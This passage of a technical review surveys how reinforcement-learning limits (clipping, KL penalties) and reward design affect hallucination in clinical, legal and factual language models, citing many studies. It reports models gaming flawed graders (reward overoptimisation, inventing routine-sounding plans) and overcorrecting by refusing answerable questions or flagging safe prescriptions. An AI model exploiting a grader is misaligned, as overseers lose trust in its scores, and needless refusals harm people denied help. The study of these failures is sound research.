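| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.522 | 0.416 | 0.235 |
| Constant KL penalty, with resets | 0.138 | 0.528 | 0.448 | 0.239 |
| Varying KL penalty, no resets | 0.134 | 0.530 | 0.439 | 0.241 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.246 |

Reinforcement learning with only one of the two changes improved the wording but hardly affected precision. Precision rose by about 0.04 when both were present. The reward was the same in every trained version, so this is rare evidence that the limit on updates can affect how many findings a model gets wrong. The evidence is weak because the results have no margins of error and it isn't clear why the two changes should improve precision only together.

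Some limit was necessary because the average reward fell towards zero early in training without a KL penalty, and training collapsed after about 6,000 steps without resets.

The adaptive penalty also relies on the sign of the advantage, which is calculated from BLEU-4, a rough guide to clinical accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 gave advantages of the same sign for 75.6% of reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards. For many of the other reports, the rule will have eased the penalty on a report that was clinically below average for its group.

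### Mental health and edited X-ray reports

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mental-R1*, changed neither the clip nor the KL penalty. Their model reads a person's written statements and assesses conditions such as depression and suicide risk. It reasons in five stages, from the event that may have caused distress to the person's mental state. The training objective adds a reward for high entropy in the early stages and for low entropy in the later ones, with the coefficient

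$$\beta_t=-M\tanh(t-\tau)$$

for stage $t$, where $M$ sets the maximum strength and $\tau$ is the stage at which the sign changes. If $\tau$ is 3, for example, the coefficients are about $0.96M$, $0.76M$, 0, $-0.76M$ and $-0.96M$.

Across eight datasets, the method's average F1 was 10.4 points higher than DAPO's. Removing the entropy term lowered the average by about 5.5 points, so roughly half the advantage came from other parts of the method, including the five stages and the reward. DAPO was only about 0.4 points ahead of ordinary GRPO, which suggests raising the upper clip limit helped little on this task.

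The entropy term doesn't depend on the advantage, so it pushes the model to be certain of its final assessment whether or not that assessment is right. For suicide risk, a confident wrong answer may be worse than an uncertain one, but both affect F1 equally.

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) edits the chest X-ray reports that the model has sampled before using them for the update, replacing incorrect sentences with the help of the radiologist's report. Training on the edited reports deals with false findings more directly than any of the limits above.

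### Uncertainty is the common signal

The general clipping rules in the previous section differ in which updates they allow to be larger. The medical and legal rules are more alike because they all use entropy.

| Method | What varies | More change allowed | Less change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAG-RL | Upper clip limit | Rewarded answers with uncertain clinical terms | None below the ordinary range |
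| JPO | Both clip limits | Rewarded tokens that are uncertain or in a consistent step | The same tokens in penalised answers |
| REVA-PO | KL penalty | Good reports that the reference model finds uncertain | Bad reports that the reference model finds uncertain |
| Mental-R1 | Entropy term | More varied wording in early stages | Less varied wording in late stages |

EAG-RL, JPO and REVA-PO all allow a larger update when the model was uncertain and the answer scored well. This makes sense if the answer reflects something new to the model, but some uncertain answers that score well are lucky guesses. For example, about one in ten patients with a 10% risk of dying will die, and an answer that predicted the death for a poor reason earns a high reward. EAG-RL gives that answer the widest clipping range if the model was uncertain about its clinical terms.

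Entropy also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong word could cause. In a discharge summary, a model might be as unsure between "penicillin" and "latex" after "allergic to" as it is between "seeing" and "reviewing" after "thank you for". An entropy-based rule would give both choices the same clipping range, even though only the first could hurt someone.

None of these methods bases its limits on the harm an error would do, and their rewards mostly ignore harm too. EAG-RL's prediction reward is symmetric, so it penalizes a 10% risk estimate for a patient who dies exactly as much as a 90% estimate for one who survives. JPO's sentence reward depends only on the size of the relative error. If the court imposed 12 months, predictions of 10 and 14 months both score about 0.61, although a 14-month sentence would keep someone in prison longer than the court decided.

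A clipping rule based on harm would be hard to design. Leaving out a real allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one, and narrowing the clipping range for every statement about allergies would slow training that corrects these errors as well as training that reinforces them.

### Unsupported statements go mostly unmeasured

None of the papers on these systems reports a hallucination rate. EAG-RL's scores depend only on the final probability, so the model could misstate a laboratory value in its reasoning and still rank the patient correctly.

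JPO's experts rated the statement of facts only as satisfactory or not, so their ratings don't distinguish invented facts from missing ones. That difference matters in one case printed in the paper, where a man broke his neighbour's leg by pushing him during a dispute. The model started from a sentence of about a year and reduced it to 10 months on the grounds that the man "voluntarily surrendered", but the printed facts mention no surrender, and the court imposed 12 months. JPO's reward doesn't check the surrender claim itself, and it gave the answer full marks for the article and the charge and 0.61 for the sentence.

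REVA-PO comes closest to measuring unsupported statements. Its precision of 0.569 means that about 43% of the positive labels in its reports had no match in the radiologist's report, down from about 47% before reinforcement learning. In one example report from Guo and colleagues, the final stage of training removed three invented findings, including a collapsed area of lung. But the 14 CheXpert labels don't record where a finding is. In another example, an earlier version of the model placed a consolidation in the left lung instead of the right, and CheXpert would count that label as correct.

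## Do conservative updates reduce hallucination?

Limiting updates can help a model keep facts it already knows, but it doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. The reward usually matters more. If the reward doesn't penalise false statements, a tighter limit mostly delays the harm. If it penalises false statements but not omissions, a looser limit can even reduce them, because the model learns to say less. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with KL penalties, so it is only indirect evidence about clipping.

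### Less harm or slower harm?

One reason to prefer small updates is that the model uses the same parameters across cases, so a smaller update should disturb less of what it already gets right elsewhere. Small updates also make the model slower to exploit a flawed grader. If the grader accepts any follow-up plan that sounds routine, the model will learn to invent such plans, but learning this slowly gives the developer more chances to notice and stop training.

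Smaller updates can delay a hallucination that the grader rewards without preventing it. Suppose each update multiplies the odds that a summary reports a chest X-ray that never happened by about 1.105. The error then goes from 1% of summaries to 50% in 46 updates. With updates half as large, it takes 92. A developer who stops both runs after 46 updates will find the error in 50% of one model's summaries and 9% of the other's, and may conclude that small updates prevent hallucination. But the model trained with smaller updates has also learned only about half as much of whatever the grader got right. A fair comparison would match the runs on useful skill, not just on the number of updates.

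### Protecting facts the model already knows

The clearest evidence that conservative updates reduce hallucination comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of 8,000 facts it didn't know and 8,000 it did. They then tested it on other facts it had known reliably before training, and counted each newly wrong answer as a hallucination.

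Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. To prevent this, Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the model saved after one pass through the known facts.

| Training | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | – |
| Standard, known and new facts | 78.0% | 94.6% |
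| With a penalty on parameter change | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| With the KL penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The KL penalty preserved most of the old knowledge and only slightly reduced learning of the new. Penalising changes in the parameters was much less effective, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding in a toy task that KL predicts forgetting better than parameter change does.

When only the weight of the KL penalty varied, the model learned new facts quickly at weights of 0.1 and 0.5 but lost more old ones. At 1.5, it lost fewer old facts but needed many more passes to learn the new ones. Using a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning as the penalty's frozen reference slowed learning and gave the lowest accuracy on old facts of all the copies tested.

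The model lost more of the facts it knew only shakily, meaning it answered correctly after some prompts but not others. Accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 43% with standard training and to 58% with the penalty. Knowledge of rare drugs and diagnoses may often be this shaky.

Kaplan and colleagues trace the damage to interference between similar names. The model made mistakes about real cities after learning about invented places such as "Bergadena", whose names combined pieces of real ones. Learning up to a million places named with random codes caused almost no forgetting. Drug names often resemble one another, so the same interference could occur in a clinical model.

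These results support a KL penalty towards a fixed copy of the model more than a clip, whose point of comparison changes with every batch. The harm also came from new facts, and reinforcement learning may introduce fewer of them because it rewards text the model can already write. The closest parallel in reinforcement learning is Çağatan and colleagues' quadratic penalty, which preserved more general skill than the clip did.

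### Right answers with false reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false statements that it made up itself. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions. The models reasoned at length before answering, but the reward depended only on the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer correctly. GRPO gives the false statement the same positive advantage as the rest of the text.

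Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the models picked it before and after the update that rewarded it. After the update, the models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. The models generally retained what they had learned after a second pass over the training data.

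Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the training with a KL penalty on one of the two datasets. The penalty reduced the average rise by about a tenth, from 5.66 points to 5.14, though for one of the six models the rise was slightly larger with the penalty. The coefficient was only 0.001, a common setting that hardly restrains a policy when rewards differ by 1. A stronger penalty might have reduced the rise more.

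The effect was largest on hard questions, where few of the sampled answers were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this may be because GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large advantage, which also reinforces any false statement in its reasoning. Clipping rules such as GAPO, which give the widest clipping range to an answer that is the only correct one, might strengthen the effect.

These percentages don't measure how often the models would hallucinate in ordinary use, because picking a false statement from a list isn't the same as writing it unprompted. But the models also assigned sharply higher probability to the false statements in the training set after the update, with no comparable rise for false statements from outside it.

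### What happens when only the KL weight changes

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, varied the KL weight and measured hallucination directly. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 if a second model found no contradiction between the answer and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise.

With a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to avoid false statements by writing very short answers that contained little information. Its hallucination rate fell, but so did its AlpacaEval score. A weight of 0.003 limited the updates more tightly and kept the answers informative.

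This happens because the reward, like the precision-only reward for discharge summaries, gives the maximum score to an accurate but incomplete answer. The KL penalty discourages such answers because the reference model usually writes more complete ones.

The best KL penalty weight seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues used 0.003 for their main 4-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter one, whose AlpacaEval score hardly changed. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the penalty wasn't the only safeguard.

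Changing the reward had a much clearer effect on hallucination. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. For long answers, the hallucination rate measures unsupported claims, as before. For short answers, it is the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly when it is allowed to say "I don't know".

| Reward | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
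|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, scored by a judge model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction in the whole answer | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The reward for general quality made long answers slightly less accurate. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one example, the judge model raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The strict reward reduced hallucination most, mainly by removing false claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

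An experiment on a different task supports the objection that limiting updates only slows the harm. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to reach a target viewpoint by exploring. Its success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 15.0% after GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, and to 9.4% with a weight of 0.01. The stronger penalty reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

### Overoptimising a reward model

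In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how policies exploit flawed graders. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. At first both scores rose, but with enough optimisation the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

A KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance from the starting policy, but did not measurably improve the large model's score at that distance. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, in that it could keep the policy from moving too far. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

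Later theory helps to explain why distance matters. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the average score that a reward model gives the current policy and the average score that the policy deserves:

$$|\text{average given}-\text{average deserved}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\times\;e_{\text{train}}$$

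Here $e_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from its training distribution. The weight $w$ is an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under that distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}$ is the average over that distribution.

Suppose 1% of those answers contained an invented allergy and the typical error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 2% of the current policy's answers contain one and the policy hasn't otherwise changed, the square root is about 1.005, so the average score can be wrong by at most about 0.05. If 50% contain one, the square root is about 5 and the average score can be wrong by up to about 0.25. The limit rises, even with the same reward model, because the policy now produces much more of the text that the reward model may score incorrectly.

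The bound gives the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller. It depends on where the policy ends up, not on the size of each update, so fifty small updates can raise it as much as five large ones. Staying close doesn't remove the reward model's original errors, because the square root in the bound never falls below 1. Tang and colleagues also analyse clipping, but they clip the log-ratio inside the KL estimate, which is different from PPO's clip.

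### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model hallucinates less if it answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, but many reward functions discourage that answer. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right, and clipping the policy updates doesn't change that.

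Shi and colleagues called the resulting loss of refusals a "hallucination tax". They trained with PPO and split each batch of 1,024 answers into four minibatches, so the clip could act on three of the updates. Even so, after ordinary training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model declined to answer none of the unanswerable word problems. It declined 79% of them when a tenth of the training questions were unanswerable.

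That remedy worked less well for some models. With the same mix of questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model still declined only 4% of the word problems, and it learned to refuse reliably only when about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. The remedy also lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 90% to 85% on school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition, though its accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500.

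Atmakuru and Goyal found a related effect on questions where one option was a false statement and the correct answer was "None of the above". After training had rewarded the false statement, the models chose "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often on average. A model may therefore abstain less often because it has learned something false, as well as because training rewards guessing.

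Chen and colleagues' strict reward has the opposite bias. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it always receives a reward of 1, and an unconstrained policy would maximize its reward by refusing every question. The 8-billion-parameter model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge. Chen and colleagues credit a moderate KL penalty with preserving the model's correct answers, since the smallest change that increases the reward is to refuse only where the model would probably be wrong.

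### Clinical notes and exam questions

REVA-PO is the only medical system in the previous section with a comparison that kept the reward fixed, varied the limit and measured something close to unsupported findings. Other clinical studies changed the reward instead.

Jhaveri and colleagues, who rewarded clinical notes for both precision and recall, state their objective as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

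where $y_j$ is one of $k=3$ notes for conversation $x$, $r_j$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. This contains no probability ratio, clip or KL penalty. The training software, Unsloth, may have added some of these, but the paper gives no settings for them.

On conversations like those in training, the hallucination and omission rates each fell by about five percentage points. On a second dataset not used in training, unsupported claims fell from 11.4% to 9.2% and missing facts from about 35% to 30%. GPT-5 also counted fewer omissions there, most clearly in the sections on the patient's own account and the treatment plan, though the paper shows GPT-5's counts only in charts.

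Jhaveri and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave zero to any note whose combined precision and recall fell below 0.6. The model reached nearly the same combined score in two passes through the data instead of three. On the second dataset, however, unsupported claims fell only to 10.4%. These results show that hallucination and omission can fall together when the reward counts both, but they do not show whether a tighter limit would have helped.

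A reward for correctness alone can increase hallucination. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions. One version used GRPO with a reward for the correct choice and the required format. Another added rewards meant to encourage faithful and complete reasoning. The paper also trained both versions from a "cold start" model, which had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

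The table shows how many unsupported claims the judge models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-5, counted per answer on three sets of questions. The last two columns show the number of sound medical claims per answer and the accuracy on MedQA, the set used in training.

| Version | Unsupported, MedQA | Unsupported, MedMCQA | Unsupported, MedXpertQA | Sound claims, MedQA | Accuracy, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
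| Before training | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 6.38 | 41.95% |
| Correctness reward | 1.21 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 6.85 | 50.35% |
| Added rewards | 1.06 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 9.28 | 52.41% |
| Cold start, correctness reward | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 11.09 | 51.07% |
| Cold start, added rewards | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 12.95 | 53.07% |

Training for correctness raised accuracy by eight points on MedQA and nearly doubled the number of unsupported claims. The added rewards reversed part of that increase, but every trained version still made more unsupported claims per answer than the original model on all three datasets.

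Counts per answer can mislead because longer explanations have more room for errors. As a share of unsupported and sound claims combined, unsupported claims on MedQA made up roughly 10% before training, 15% with the correctness reward and 10% with the added rewards. For the cold-start versions, the rates were about 7% and 6%. By this measure, the best version hallucinated less than the original model, though much of the improvement may come from imitating DeepSeek-R1. Gu and colleagues give no scores for the cold-start model before reinforcement learning, so the effect of imitation is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning.

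The model earns the added rewards for separating its analysis from its conclusion, referring back to the analysis, and staying on topic in one language. These rewards don't measure whether a claim is true. Correctness still accounts for 10 of the 12 available points. A reward that compared each claim with the facts of the case might do more to reduce hallucination.

Gu and colleagues' stated objective includes a KL penalty but no clip. They report that training could be unstable because the KL divergence from the reference model grew quickly, particularly without the cold start. The versions may therefore differ in how far they moved from the reference model as well as in what they were rewarded for.

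### Tight limits and a chest X-ray benchmark

Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, trained a model with both a narrow clip and a strong KL penalty. They started from MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on medical data, and taught it to imitate 2,000 written explanations of chest X-rays. They then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 more images, rewarding it for matching the correct diagnostic labels. The clip settings were 0.15 and 0.22, and the KL coefficient was 0.15, 150 times the value Shi and colleagues used.

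In early runs, the model began to repeat itself as its entropy dropped sharply. Berger and colleagues then added the probability ratio, the clip and the KL penalty together, and the collapses stopped. These changes helped keep training stable, but the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

The next table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score across all labels. The CheXpert images come from Stanford Hospital and the NIH images from the US National Institutes of Health.

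| Stage | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Original MedGemma | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After imitation | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After GRPO | 0.346 | 0.243 |

GRPO improved the score on CheXpert by 23% and lowered it on NIH by 19%. Berger and colleagues think the model learned a labelling convention. The training images used the same 14 labels as CheXpert, with the same definitions, while the NIH labels came from a different procedure. The model could therefore increase its reward by learning habits that matched CheXpert's labels, without getting better at reading X-rays. They point to a similar pattern in an NVIDIA model trained with far more data, which scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH.

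Another possibility is that GRPO partly undid the imitation stage, since both final scores are close to the original model's. But the scores for individual conditions don't fit a simple return to the original model. On the NIH images, the score rose from zero in the original model to 0.317 in the final one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but fell from 0.482 to 0.312 for an enlarged heart. With about 500 test images from each source and no margins of error, some of these differences may be chance.

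The paper's validation results come closer to measuring unsupported claims than macro-F1 does. Averaged over all the labels that the model reported, precision fell from 0.480 after imitation to 0.343 after GRPO with the simpler of two rewards, while recall rose from 0.365 to 0.455. About 66% of the reported labels were therefore wrong, compared with 52% before. The model reported more false labels despite the narrow clip and the strong KL penalty. Berger and colleagues didn't train a version with looser limits, which might have reported even more.

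## Do conservative updates prevent overcorrection?

Conservative updates don't reliably prevent overcorrection. When a grader fails a whole answer over one false claim, training also pushes against the true claims around it, and the model can raise its score by making fewer claims. A tighter clip slows this change but doesn't alter its direction. In the experiments that reduced the problem, researchers changed the reward or the words that training penalised, without changing the clip. Small updates may be better at preserving skills outside the training task, but they also slow the correction of dangerous behaviour.

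### How one false claim makes a model say less

Suppose a grader passes a discharge summary only if the record supports every claim, and each claim the model writes has a 5% chance of being wrong. A summary with ten claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with five claims about 77%. Leaving out half the claims therefore raises the expected reward, although each omitted claim had a 95% chance of being true.

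GRPO turns this preference into pressure on individual words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, write the part of the update that comes from the factual tokens in a failed answer as

$$A\Big(\sum_{t\in\mathcal H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_{t\in\mathcal F}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of hallucinated tokens, $\mathcal F$ is the set of tokens in supported claims, and $A$ is the answer's negative advantage. Both sums have the same multiplier, which was −2.65 for the one failure among eight summaries. The second sum is usually much longer. In one 8-billion-parameter model's answers to financial questions, only 2.8% of tokens were hallucinated on average, yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination.

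Some of the pressure on true claims cancels out, as in the eight-summary example. But if the model gets a drug dose right 19 times in 20, summaries that state the dose fail slightly more often than summaries that omit it. Training then makes the model less likely to state doses, including correct ones.

The clip applies the same limits to true and false words in a failed answer. Suppose the model mentions a necessary kidney test in 80% of summaries, the mention depends on a single token, and every batch lowers that token's probability to the edge of the clip range. The share of summaries mentioning the test falls to about 9% in ten batches with $\varepsilon=0.2$, or in 21 batches with $\varepsilon=0.1$. JPO's narrower range for important tokens in penalised answers would slow this decline further, while ELPO's wider range after an irrecoverable error would make the model lose any correct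 sentences that follow the error faster.

### Penalising only the wrong words

BALTO changes the advantages and keeps the ordinary clip. An evaluator model splits each answer into claims, checks them against the source document, and marks the smallest wrong part of each false claim. For example, if only the figure is wrong in the claim "revenue fell by 11.4%", the evaluator marks only "11.4%".

Each marked token gets an advantage of −1. If there are $N^-$ marked tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets $N^-/N^+$, and all other tokens get zero. For example, if draft B, the summary with the invented allergy, has 4 marked tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. The advantages add up to zero, so the total positive weight on supported tokens equals the total negative weight on marked ones. An answer without false claims produces no update, which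 removes the incentive to pad answers with safe facts.

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with three other methods, using a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28. Two were versions of GRPO. One rewarded only answers without hallucinations, and the other rewarded answers according to their share of correct claims. The third, FSPO, reverses the advantage for true claims in penalised answers and for false claims in rewarded ones.

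The table shows results on the financial questions for Qwen3 models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. "Informative" is the percentage with at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

| Method | 8B, faithful | 8B, informative | 4B, faithful | 4B, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.6 | – | 57.1 | – |
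| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 90.2 | 39.1 | 82.0 | 23.3 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7 | 51.1 | 78.2 | 43.6 |
| FSPO | 59.4 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 42.9 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

With the pass/fail reward, most answers from both models made fewer claims than before. BALTO reduced this loss of claims and was the most faithful method, but 42% of the larger model's answers and 58% of the smaller model's still made fewer claims than the original.

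These figures probably overstate the overcorrection, because the informativeness score counts false claims as well as true ones. An answer that drops one false claim and keeps every true one counts as uninformative. When a separate judge model compared whole answers from the 4B model, it rated GRPO with the proportional reward above BALTO in 57.7% of comparisons. The loss of informativeness also depends on the task. On ConFiQA, a set of questions whose source documents contradict well-known facts, all the reinforcement-learning methods scored above 92% for informativeness.

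The positive advantages also mattered for accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed them and trained the 8B model with only the penalties, faithfulness fell to 78.2% and informativeness to 36.1%. When they gave every supported token a full +1 advantage, informativeness rose to 77.4%, but faithfulness dropped to 49.6%.

BALTO also depends on correct labels. Marking a random 20% of the supported tokens as false cut faithfulness to 76.5% and informativeness to 43.4%. Missing 20% of the false tokens did much less harm. Human annotators checked 90 answers and found that about 19% of the claims the evaluator had marked as false were fine, so the more damaging kind of error is realistic. The same evaluator produced the faithfulness scores.

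On RAGTruth, another set of document-based tasks, BALTO's gradients had an average norm of 0.02, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for methods that score whole answers. Its updates were conservative in that sense, but only because most words had little or no advantage.

### A second signal for descriptions of images

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to judge which words should be penalized. The model describes an image, then scores its own words twice, once with the image alone and once with the image plus a list of its objects and some reference captions. If the extra information makes a word more likely, it probably supports that word.

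SARGO turns this comparison into a weight on each token's advantage. Suppose the extra information makes "dog" twice as likely and "frisbee" half as likely, relative to the average word in the description. In a description with an advantage of +1, "dog" gets +2 and "frisbee" gets +0.5. In one with an advantage of −1, SARGO inverts the weights, so "dog" gets −0.5 and "frisbee" gets −2. SARGO applies these weights only when the overall advantage has the same sign as a separate advantage for avoiding hallucination. If a description scores badly only because it is too short, for example, all its words get the same negative advantage.

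The reward is higher when a description covers more of the real objects, and lower when it invents objects or is much shorter or more repetitive than the original model's. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on AMBER, a test of image descriptions. "Invented" is the percentage of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, and "covered" is the percentage of real objects that the description mentions.

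| Version | Invented | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 74.2 |
| GRPO, same reward | 7.2 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 3.9 | 76.2 |
| SARGO, no reward for coverage | 4.1 | 62.3 |
| SARGO, no penalty for short or repetitive answers | 1.7 | 58.0 |

The last version invented the fewest objects, but its answers were extremely short and left out many real objects. It would have ranked first on a test that measured only hallucination. Every trained version used a clip setting of 0.2, so clipping didn't prevent this overcorrection. The comparison with GRPO, which used the same reward, suggests that weighting the words separately helped the model invent fewer objects and omit fewer real ones.

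### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

A model can also overcorrect by declining to answer too often. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, studied a common remedy for guessing, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward $r_u$ in between for "uncertain". Under GRPO, an uncertain answer has a negative advantage exactly when

$$P_r>\frac{r_u}{1-r_u}\,P_w$$

where $P_r$ and $P_w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers in the group. With $r_u=0.5$, training discourages uncertainty whenever right answers outnumber wrong ones, and encourages it whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

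The same reward can therefore produce too few uncertain answers in one model and too many in another. Qwen3-8B was already good at the maths problems, and its rate of uncertain answers stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B got most of them wrong, and with $r_u$ at 0.5 or above, its rate of uncertain answers rose to 100% during training. As correct answers became rare, the model received little reward for attempting the problems. The training objective included both a clip and a KL penalty, but neither prevented the collapse.

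Zeng and colleagues stabilised training with two changes. They compared right and wrong answers only with each other, and gave an uncertain answer the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

$$\gamma=\frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u)-\frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

where $P_u$ is the share of uncertain answers. In a group with five right answers, two wrong and one uncertain, $\gamma$ is about 0.49, so training still encourages some uncertainty. With one right, one wrong and six uncertain, it is about −0.34, and training discourages it. The full method also smooths and rescales $\gamma$. With this factor, Llama's rate of uncertain answers was 39% on maths and 47% on general questions. Without it, the rate was about 80% on both.

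Some overcorrection probably remained. On general multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B got 79.7% of the questions it chose to answer right with UCPO, and 73.5% with ordinary GRPO. But the GRPO model correctly answered 46% of the questions that the UCPO model declined. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but UCPO also seems to have made the model decline some questions it could have answered without guessing.

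MediQ is a set of clinical cases, some of which give too little information to answer. The GRPO model declined none of these. The UCPO model declined 44% of them, but about 35% of all its refusals were on cases it could have answered.

### False alarms about prescriptions

In medication safety, overcorrection would show up as warnings about safe prescriptions. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to check a prescription against a patient's profile, including allergies, kidney function and current drugs. The patients were synthetic, and the 729 test cases involved drugs that didn't appear in training.

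Every model first learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning. One copy then learned Context Unrolling, which means writing out a check of each type of risk before deciding whether to flag it. Another copy trained with GRPO, using a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28 and no KL penalty. Its reward penalized missing an unsafe prescription most heavily.

GRPO produced the highest recall of unsafe prescriptions (98.9%), and Context Unrolling produced the highest overall accuracy (94.5%). The table shows recall for five of the models, followed by the percentage of safe prescriptions each one wrongly flagged. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard came already trained to detect harmful content.

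| Model | After imitation | Context Unrolling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4 / 24.6 | 97.1 / 17.1 | 95.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.6 / 13.4 | 96.0 / 7.2 | 97.6 / 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 / 20.3 | 96.3 / 13.1 | 98.7 / 27.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3 / 16.9 | 96.6 / 10.9 | 98.4 / 28.3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3 / 15.4 | 96.6 / 16.9 | 98.4 / 40.1 |

GRPO raised the false-alarm rate in seven of the 12 models and lowered it in five. ShieldGemma-2B is the clearest case of overcorrection. Judging by the reported accuracies, the test set has about 350 safe and 380 unsafe prescriptions. After GRPO, the model caught about 12 more unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged about 86 more safe ones, or roughly seven extra false alarms for each additional unsafe prescription it caught.

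Seven unnecessary checks may be acceptable to prevent one dangerous prescription, depending partly on the harm it could cause. The reward was also meant to encourage caution. But a pharmacist who is warned about 40% of safe prescriptions may start to ignore the warnings. Context Unrolling raised this model's recall to 96.6% with only about five more false alarms. All the models used the same reward and clip range, so neither setting alone explains why some overcorrected and others improved.

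### Does staying close preserve other skills?

The best general argument for conservative updates is that they protect what the model can already do. In "RL's Razor", Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to KL divergence from the starting model. They also tested why reinforcement learning usually moves a model less than imitation does.

One study compared four training methods on science questions. Two learned from the model's own answers and two from answers written elsewhere, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. With or without negative examples, training on the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The GRPO runs, which trained on the model's own answers, had no KL penalty, so the source of the training text seems to have kept the model close to its starting point.

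Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. With a pass/fail reward, the always-passing policy closest to the old policy is the old policy with its failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-passing policy that the model can represent.

That solution would cause little overcorrection. If half the summaries have ten claims and half have five, with the pass rates given earlier, removing the failures raises the share of short summaries only from 50% to 56%. But to remove only its failures, the model must be able to tell which of its claims are false. If it can't, it can pass more often only by writing fewer claims.

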